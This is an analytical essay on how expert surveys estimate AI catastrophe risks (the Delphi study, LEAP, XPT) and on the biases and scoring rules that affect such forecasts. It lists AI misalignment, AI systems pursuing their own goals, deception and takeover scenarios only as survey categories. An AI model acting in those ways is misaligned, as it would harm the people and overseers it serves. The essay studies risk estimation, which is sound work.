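Comparing the estimates for two scenarios is hard even when readers know the threshold, date and condition behind each estimate. A gap between the estimates may reflect a real difference in what experts believe, or it may come from chance or from asking different people about each scenario. The way the organisers divide possible futures into scenarios can also create or hide a gap.

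### Twenty-four risks on one scale

Saeri and colleagues designed their Delphi study to compare AI risks with one another systematically, which few surveys have done. They took their 24 risks from a catalogue that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each one, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", over the five years to September 2030. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

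Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance, on average, of reaching the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference point and warn that small changes to how the levels are defined could move individual risks across it.

The table shows seven of the risks. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and "misalignment" means AI systems acting against human goals or values.

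| Risk | Experts who rated it | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | Not given | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | Not given | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
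| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

Two of these figures, 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information, come from PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. They are less reliable than the rest because the same article misreports another of the study's results.

The study's best-known list, its five "most severe" risks, ranks them by expected severity rather than by the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines expected severity as the average of the five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. This average can't distinguish a risk certain to reach level 3 from one equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic, since both score 3. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points. The MIT AI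 Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, names these three as the most severe, but power centralisation scored only 0.02 lower.

Axios reported that the five risks on the list "stood out with higher probabilities". But the list includes false information, at 12.8%, and omits environmental harm and misalignment, both at about 17%.

### Which gaps are larger than chance?

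The 95% intervals make it possible to estimate whether chance could explain the gap between two risks. Dividing an interval's width by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives the standard error (SE), a measure of how much the average would vary from one sample of experts to another. If two separate groups of experts rated the two risks, the size of the gap relative to chance is:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

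For dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, both standard errors are about 2.4 points. The gap is 4.9 points, so *z* is about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so these estimates don't show that experts consider one risk more likely to be catastrophic than the other. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, which gives a *z* of about 2.6. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in a hundred, so the experts probably do rate those two risks differently, even though the intervals overlap slightly.

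Five of the risks in the table have intervals, which makes ten pairs. The only other pair with a *z* above the usual cut-off of 1.96 is weapons and cyberattacks compared with false information, at 2.1.

The full list of 24 risks contains 276 pairs. If experts considered all the risks equally likely to be catastrophic, about 14 pairs would pass the usual cut-off by chance. A strict correction for this raises the cut-off to about 3.7. With standard errors like those above, two risks would then have to differ by nearly 13 points. Only risks below about 9% could differ that much from dangerous capabilities. The study may therefore separate the top of the list from the bottom, but it can't put the risks near the top in order.

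These calculations assume that nobody rated both risks, but many people probably did. If people who give one risk a high number tend to give the other a high number too, the test is too cautious. For example, if all 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics also rated dangerous capabilities, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the *z* for that pair would rise from 1.4 to about 1.9, still just short of the usual cut-off. On the same assumptions, the *z* for dangerous capabilities and false information would rise to about 3.5. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so an analyst can replace these assumptions with the answers of the people who rated both risks.

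### A different panel for every risk

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each estimate comes from a different group. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and some subjects may attract more worried people than others. If the people who study weapons are more pessimistic about everything than the people who study misinformation, weapons will look more dangerous even if each person considers the two risks equal. A larger study wouldn't remove this problem, because it would recruit more of the same kinds of specialists.

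Some groups were also small. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, compared with 163 for AI systems whose decisions people can't explain. If the 34 answers varied as much as the answers about dangerous capabilities, the interval around the 17% would run from about 8% to 26%.

One question avoided the problem of separate panels by letting all 272 experts choose, from all 24 risks, three that most concerned them. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, far more than chance would explain, so the panel as a whole does distinguish this risk from an average one. (PPC Land's article wrongly puts fraud and scams first.) The next four risks were each chosen by between 21.6% and 23.5% of the experts, so first and fifth place differ by only about 14 people.

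The two ways of asking sometimes produced different rankings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by expected severity. Some experts may have been thinking of harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well, or they may have chosen risks that were in the news.

### The same people, two conditions

The Delphi study's estimates differ much more clearly between the scenarios with and without new safeguards than between the risks. Expected severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with safeguards for all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues tested these differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in people's answers by size and checks whether the decreases outweigh the increases. All the differences were significant, even after a correction for running 24 tests. The researchers did not run the test on the chance of catastrophe.

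The comparison can detect small effects because each expert answered under both conditions, and subtracting one answer from the other removes most of the difference between pessimists and optimists. But the experts could see what the organisers were comparing. "Pragmatic" and "cost-effective" safeguards sound helpful, so it would be surprising if most experts had rated them useless. The test shows that the experts expected an improvement, but not that they could judge its size.

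How much the estimates fall with safeguards might show that the experts can tell the risks apart. The estimates for competitive dynamics and environmental harm were almost the same without safeguards (16.6% and 17%) but differed with them (7% and 12%). Perhaps the experts think rules can slow a race more easily than they can reduce the energy use of data centres. But very few people gave the environmental estimates, and Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

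LEAP's spring 2026 survey used the same people to compare two speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts' estimates that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
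|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A fivefold gap is larger than the twofold effect that AI Impacts produced by changing a question's wording. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic experts explained the gap by writing that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

The experts evidently have a different view of how AI would affect each outcome, rather than simply multiplying every bad one by five. For losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is 52% more. The gap was smaller for earlier years, at 24% for 2026 and 43% for 2028, as one would expect if the two scenarios diverge gradually. The median expert also expected two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number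 as now, but gave a roughly 25% chance that the number would reach four or more with rapid progress.

However, as with the Delphi safeguards, anyone who sees slow and rapid progress described side by side will feel some pressure to give them different numbers. The institute could measure that pressure by showing half the panel only the slow scenario and the other half only the rapid one. If the gap stayed near fivefold, the experts probably already believed the risks differed that much before anyone asked them to compare the two.

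### Two panels and nearly the same event

LEAP's question about smaller disasters (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) can be roughly compared with the Delphi study. An event that killed a million people would also meet LEAP's threshold, so LEAP's probability should generally be higher than the Delphi estimate for any single risk over a similar period.

LEAP's estimate may instead be lower. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. The institute adds that experts gave a one-in-four chance of one by 2031, but doesn't make clear whether that figure assumes the event happens by 2050. If the figure assumes this, the probability by 2031 is about 62% × 25%, or 15%, which is below the Delphi figure for six of the seven risks in the first table. If not, LEAP's 25% for harm from any AI source is only slightly above the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

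Some of this is a matter of definition. LEAP asked about a single event, while at least one Delphi expert added up losses over time. This expert treated $20 billion a year in losses from false information as catastrophic, apparently by dividing the $100 billion threshold by five, and doubted that any amount of money could keep losses from AI misinformation "below $100B in 5 years". Thousands of small frauds could reach that total without any of them meeting LEAP's definition. Another Delphi expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. The Delphi study also counted intangible harm and assumed no new safeguards.

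The statistics differ too, since the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. Multiplying LEAP's two medians may not give the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2031. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the panels disagree about AI, but it does show that one panel's estimates can't be ranked against the other's.

The two surveys also divide the causes of harm differently. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They less often mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The Delphi study puts cyberattacks and weapons in a single category, so we can't tell from its 21.0% figure whether experts would have distinguished between them.

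### Experts who chose between catastrophes

For *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible, so they did not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

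The survey described five scenarios:

- A single superintelligent system takes control.
- Many AI systems seek influence, and people lose control of them during a crisis.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose their influence over the future.
- AI leads to a devastating war.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median answers for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for a sixth option, "other scenarios", was 20%. Judged by these medians, the group hardly distinguished between the named scenarios.

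The researchers did distinguish between the scenarios, but they disagreed about which was most likely. One might give 50% to superintelligence and 5% to war, while another gave the reverse. Similar medians can hide strong opposing views, much as people with the same p(doom) can have different expectations. The researchers also weren't confident in their answers. Their median rating of their own certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random. The survey's similar medians therefore don't show that all the scenarios are equally dangerous, though the researchers may have formed firmer views since 2020.

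### People who worry about everything

In the XPT, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. The Forecasting Research Institute calls these predictions "highly correlated across topics". A simple way to think about this is to divide each estimate into parts:

estimate = person's general level of worry + scenario's own danger + anything specific to that person and scenario

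A strong correlation across topics suggests that the first part is large. If so, much of the disagreement about AI comes from how worried people tend to be in general. Averaging over a panel doesn't remove this part, because the average depends on how many worried people the organisers recruited.

How much general worry distorts the comparison between scenarios depends on the survey's design. In LEAP, where each person compares slow and rapid progress, it largely cancels out. In the Delphi study, where different people rated different risks, it can create a false gap between two scenarios or hide a real one. It also reduces the amount of independent evidence, because one person's high answers to 24 questions may all reflect the same opinion.

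The correlation could reasonably be explained by something other than a gloomy temperament. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly should give higher estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war alike. AI might also make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Or people may use numbers differently, so that one person writes 1% for "very unlikely" and another writes 0.01%. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested giving participants a personality test, which would at least show whether anxious people give higher estimates for every risk.

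The gap between experts and superforecasters offers some evidence, but its meaning depends on how we measure it. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which suggests a disagreement particular to AI. But the ratios were nearly the same. The experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from nuclear war, the experts' 0.55% was about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, according to figures in the comments on the announcement. We would expect such similar ratios from experts in different subjects if most of the gap came from a general difference between experts and superforecasters.

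General worry can't fully explain the estimates, because people gave very different numbers to different dangers. The superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, for which their median was 0.01%. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%, and his figure for engineered pandemics was about 33 times as high. Existential risk includes some disasters short of extinction, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Both sets of estimates distinguish sharply between the two dangers, but at least one must be badly wrong about which is more likely.

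### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Some scenarios in these surveys are much more detailed than others. People often judge a detailed version of a scenario to be more likely than a simpler version that covers it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told students about a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

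Their experiment with professional forecasters is closer to the estimates for AI. At a conference in July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

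Critics have objected that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and that the error becomes less common when people are asked about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman found the second effect themselves. On a question about heart attacks in men, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25% when they were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Asking about frequencies helps with medical questions, but it is hard to do for an AI takeover, because there aren't 100 similar cases to imagine.

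The same pattern appears in AI Impacts' question about loss of control, which received higher estimates than the general question that included it. Respondents could therefore give a detailed story about an escaped AI a higher probability than a vague one about economic decline, even if the decline is more likely.

### Splitting a scenario into parts

Listing the different ways in which something could happen can raise estimates too. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. In their theory, each description *A* has a level of support *s*(*A*), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* compared with an alternative *B* is:

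*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

If *A* can happen in two separate ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then mentioning them reminds people of possibilities they might have missed:

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. They gave "natural causes" 58% on average. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. A finer split into seven causes produced an impossible total of 127%.

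Splitting sometimes improved the answers. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the 73% was closer to the truth than the 58%. Someone who favours a detailed list of AI risks could argue that the list likewise corrects for people's failure to think of every danger. But the split into seven pushed the estimate too high, and nobody could have known when to stop splitting without the true figure.

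The Delphi study describes some risks in much more detail than others. Its description of dangerous capabilities lists eight abilities, including deception, cyber-offence and weapons development, and adds that harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failures. Its description of environmental harm mentions little more than energy use and the materials in hardware. Support theory suggests that the extra detail alone would raise the estimate for dangerous capabilities. But the longer description also covers a broader risk, so the study can't show how much of the gap between the estimates comes from the wording. A new version could measure the effect of wording by giving half the experts a shorter description of the same risk.

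### The pull of equal shares

An organiser can also change an estimate by changing which other answers are listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full list gave this category about 8%. Another group saw a list with several of the named causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but the group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

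A judged probability depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argue that people start by giving each possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little. They asked some people for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked others for the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the first group's answers leaned towards one-half and the second group's towards one-seventh.

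The Delphi study offered five levels of harm, so an expert with no idea what to expect might give each level 20%. The study's two highest estimates, 21.5% and 21.0%, are close to that. This could be a coincidence, and people don't always divide their answers evenly. When AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, the median for the worst was 5%. The Delphi experts didn't divide theirs evenly for every risk either, since six of the 24 risks received less than 10% at the catastrophic level.

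Even a partial pull towards equal shares would make scenarios harder to tell apart. If an expert believes that one risk has a 1% chance of being catastrophic and another has a 10% chance, but each answer falls halfway between that belief and 20%, the answers are 10.5% and 15%. The second answer is then only about 1.4 times the first, instead of ten times, and the Delphi study might not be able to distinguish that difference from chance. Both answers are also above 10%, the level that 18 of the study's risks reached.

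The same doubt applies to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. An even split across its six categories would give each about 17%, and the medians of 10–12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for the rest combined are not far from that. The researchers surveyed had low confidence in their estimates, which makes this explanation more plausible, since people with little else to go on have more reason to start from equal shares.

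### Do the parts add up?

Organisers can check for some of these problems before they know what will happen. If several scenarios can't happen together, and one of them must happen whenever a catastrophe does, their probabilities should add up to the probability of the catastrophe:

*P*(*S*₁) + *P*(*S*₂) + … + *P*(*S*ₙ) = *P*(catastrophe)

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, ran a check of this kind with 52 doctors. They all read about the same patient, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. No doctor had been inconsistent, because each had estimated only one outcome. A survey that gives each AI scenario to a different group of experts could fail in the same way.

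To run the check for AI, an organiser could ask one random group for the probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100. Other groups would each estimate one cause, such as misuse, loss of control, war or accident, with an extra category for everything else. The questions would need the same threshold, deadline and conditions, and a rule for overlaps, perhaps counting each catastrophe only under the cause that came first. Suppose the first group says 5% and the other groups' answers add up to 10%. Halving each of those answers would make the total match, but the comparison between causes would still be wrong if people had overestimated the more vivid ones by more than a factor of two.

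LEAP's estimates pass a looser version of the test. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, the median for AI was 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total of about 7%, again leaving about 5% for other causes. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but it is reassuring that the implied risk from other causes is nearly the same in both scenarios.

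We can't apply the simple test to the Delphi study, because its risks overlap. A supplement describes the risks as mutually exclusive, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. When risks overlap, we can only say that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between the largest estimate and the sum of all the estimates, capped at 100%.

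The sum is still informative because it equals the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level. The experts gave 18 risks at least 10% and the other six more than 5%, so the total is at least 210%, or an expected 2.1 catastrophic risks by September 2030. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, the lowest figure the estimates allow, an average of about ten of the 24 risks would have to become catastrophic whenever at least one did. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one becoming catastrophic would be at least about 89%.

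Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring from their results that it is high, since the risks are probably correlated. A single disaster could count under several risks. For example, after regulators failed to act, a race between companies might lead to the release of a dangerous system that someone uses to attack a power grid. That would involve four of the risks. To count under ten, the disaster would also have to be catastrophic in areas such as privacy, discrimination or environmental harm. If each catastrophe counted under four risks on average, the chance of at least one within five years would be just over 50%. An expert who finds that too high would have to lower some of the 24 estimates, and the study doesn't indicate which ones.

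## Scores for calibration and discrimination, and how much data they need

An expert's estimates can add up perfectly and still all be wrong. To compare them with what happened, an analyst needs a score, enough questions with known outcomes, and a fair way of choosing those questions.

### Scores that reward honesty

For one question with stated probability *p* and outcome *y* (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), the Brier score is:

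Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both penalties, so lower is better, and the analyst averages each over all the questions. Someone who says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30 if the event happens, or 0.01 and 0.105 if it doesn't.

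Both are also proper scoring rules, which means forecasters can expect their best score by saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 10% or 50%, it is 0.25. Without the squaring, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, so she would do best to say 0% for every event she thought less likely than not.

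The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme confidence differently. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but can improve their average with good forecasts on other questions. The same forecast gets an infinite logarithmic score, so the forecaster's average stays infinite. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk because it penalizes false certainty more heavily and is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favors it for rare events with serious consequences, such as droughts in the UK.

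The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give 0% to something extremely unlikely. His objection has some force for surveys about AI, because a person who believes 0.3% but answers in whole percentages will write 0%. If the event then happens, they receive an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset. Organisers who want to use this score should let people enter probabilities well below 1%.

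Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real danger is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues would rather collect honest probabilities and let policymakers decide afterwards how much worse one mistake is than the other. They argue that the heavier penalty would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, and policymakers would no longer know what the forecasters believed.

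### One hundred questions, three forecasters

Suppose A, B and C estimate the probabilities of the same 100 events, ten of which happen. A says 10% for every event. B says 40% for 20 of the events, eight of which happen, and 2.5% for the other 80, two of which happen. C divides the events into the same two groups but says 80% for the first and 5% for the second.

A's average Brier score is 0.090, B's is 0.0675 and C's is 0.100. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

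Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, we group the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* questions, *f*ₖ is the stated probability, *o*ₖ is the share of the group's events that happened and *o* is the share of all events that happened, then:

calibration error = sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

resolution = sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*o*ₖ − *o*)²

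uncertainty = *o* × (1 − *o*)

Resolution is the usual name for discrimination in this literature. It is high when the forecaster sorts the questions into groups with very different event rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so here it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.090, for every forecaster.

C's calibration error is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.40)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.025)² = 0.0325. Its resolution is 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.10)² = 0.0225, the same as B's.

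| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.228 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.100 | 0.311 | 0.83 |

C separates the dangerous questions from the safe ones exactly as well as B, but has a worse Brier score than A, who doesn't separate them at all. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration error, and C's forecasts don't meet this criterion. Reading C's "80%" as 40% and "5%" as 2.5% would fix this by making the forecasts match B's.

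The logarithmic score puts C slightly ahead of A because it rewards C more than the Brier score does for forecasting 5% instead of 10% on the 80 questions where events were rare. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar reversal in forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but discriminated poorly, like A's, while Trinity College Dublin's discriminated better but were less well calibrated, like C's. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score (0.184 compared with 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score, the worst possible. Since the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks first, an organiser should make it before the outcomes are known.

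*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution also does not account for direction. Someone who said 0% before every event and 100% before every non-event would get the highest possible resolution. The problem would show up in their calibration error, which would also be the highest possible.

### A diagram for calibration and a curve for discrimination

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Well-calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A has one point on the diagonal, at 10%, and B has two, at 2.5% and 40%. C's two points lie below the diagonal because the events to which C gave 80% happened only 40% of the time, and those given 5% happened 2.5% of the time.

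But 20 cases is a small sample, so the long-run frequency behind the eight events could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. That is enough to reject C's 80%, but not to tell whether B should have said 30% or 50%.

Real forecasters also use dozens of different probabilities, so analysts usually group similar ones into bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change the result. Their own method requires no choices from the analyst because it sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher forecasts had the lower event rate.

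The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination. We choose a threshold and treat every forecast above it as a warning. With a threshold of 20%, B would have warned of eight of the ten events, a hit rate of 80%, and raised 12 false alarms among the 90 non-events, a rate of 13%. A threshold of 50% gives C the same two rates. Both rates reach 100% when the threshold is so low that every forecast counts as a warning, and fall to 0% when it is so high that none does. The curve joins the points for different thresholds, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis.

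The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. There are 10 × 90 = 900 possible pairs. B and C both put the event higher in 624 of them, lower in 24, and level in 252, so the area for each is (624 + 126)/900, or 0.83. A gives both cases in every pair the same forecast, so the area is 0.5, the same as guessing.

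Only the order of the forecasts affects this area. C could have said 3% and 2% and still scored 0.83. The area is enough for a government that only wants to know which scenarios to worry about first, but not for one deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring discrimination with the corresponding part of a proper score, which shows how good the forecasts would be after recalibration.

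### Why rare events defeat the scores

Uncertainty is 0.090 when events happen 10% of the time, as in the example, but only about 0.001 when they happen 0.1% of the time. Resolution can't be larger than uncertainty, so even a perfect forecaster would improve on a constant forecast of 0.1% by only about 0.001. If no events happen, the hit rate is zero divided by zero, so the ROC curve is undefined, and every point on the reliability diagram lies along the bottom edge.

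The Brier score can also favour people who deny that a danger exists. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an earthquake with a true probability of 0.1%, which they chose to be comparable to an estimate for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before its destructive 2009 earthquake. On average, a Brier score gets worse by the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. A forecast of 0% is 0.1 percentage points away, so it will tend to beat any forecast above 0.2%, such as 1 in 400.

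Under the logarithmic score, the same denial has an infinite expected penalty. But no score can make up for a lack of events. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a probability of 0.1% and another gives each 1%. Each question on which nothing happens moves the 0.1% forecaster 0.009 further ahead on the logarithmic score. A single event moves that forecaster back by 2.30 relative to the other, which cancels the lead from about 254 questions without one. Until the first event, the 0.1% forecaster will therefore be ahead whether or not that estimate is right.

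Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, finds the same problem in forecasts of financial losses and argues that the real sample size is the number of extreme outcomes, not the number of days. If a bank names a loss it expects to exceed on 2.5% of days, a 250-day period will contain about six days that help show which forecast is better. Coelho compared models on seven stock indices over periods of that length, using a standard significance test. When the test favoured the less cautious model, results from the remaining days contradicted it 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one.

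### How many questions it takes

We can calculate roughly how much evidence it would take to separate two forecasters. Suppose one gives a 1% chance to each of a series of events and the other gives 10%. Each time an event fails to happen, the evidence moves towards the lower figure by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Each time one happens, it moves towards the higher figure by a factor of ten. If 1% is correct, the average movement per question, in logarithms, is the expected log-likelihood ratio:

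0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.0713

If an observer initially found the two figures equally credible, evidence favoring one of them by 20 to 1 would make the observer about 95% confident in it. Since ln(20) is 3.00, reaching that ratio takes about 3.00/0.0713, or 42 questions.

| Correct probability | Rival estimate | Independent questions for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 21 |
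| 1% | 10% | 42 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 213 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 |

If both probabilities were ten times smaller, telling them apart would take about ten times as many questions. Showing that the lower one is right takes about twice as many questions as showing that the higher one is, because a single event is stronger evidence than a single non-event. The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and its experts put it at 3%. Telling these figures apart would take about 160 questions if the superforecasters were right and 83 if the experts were. Extinction is only one question, so the rest would have to be about other events on which the groups disagreed just as much.

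These counts assume that every event has the same probability, that the forecasters never change their numbers, and that one forecaster is exactly right. If the true probability were about 4%, the evidence would on average favour neither 1% nor 10%, however many questions we asked.

These figures are also averages. If 1% is correct, there is a 66% chance that none of the 42 events happens, in which case the evidence favors 1% by about 55 to 1. There is a 28% chance that exactly one happens, and then the evidence favors 1% by only 5 to 1.

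The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that the events are independent. Questions about cyberattacks, laboratory accidents and power failures may all depend on how fast AI improves and how well governments respond. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for such cases. If every pair of questions has the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

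effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Even small correlations between events can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Suppose each event has a 1% chance, but once one has happened, each of the others has a 2% chance. The correlation is then about 0.01, and it takes 72 questions to provide as much information as 42 independent ones. If the chance rises to 3% instead, it takes about 272. At correlations above about 0.024, no number of questions can match 42 independent ones, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. A tournament organiser would therefore learn more from 50 questions about unrelated events than from hundreds about the next generation of AI systems.

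### Judging forecasters only on the disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses two cases to show how judging forecasters only on the rare disasters that occurred, and ignoring the quiet years, discredits good forecasters. After the financial crisis of 2008, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

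Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, had answered 95% to all 100 questions in the earlier example. On the ten events that happened, D's average Brier score is 0.0025, far better than C's 0.21, B's 0.48 or A's 0.81. On all 100 questions, D's score is 0.81, about eight times as bad as C's.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster made the best use of the available information, and an "extremist" always added a large constant to the perfect forecast. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with the perfect forecaster's 1.35.

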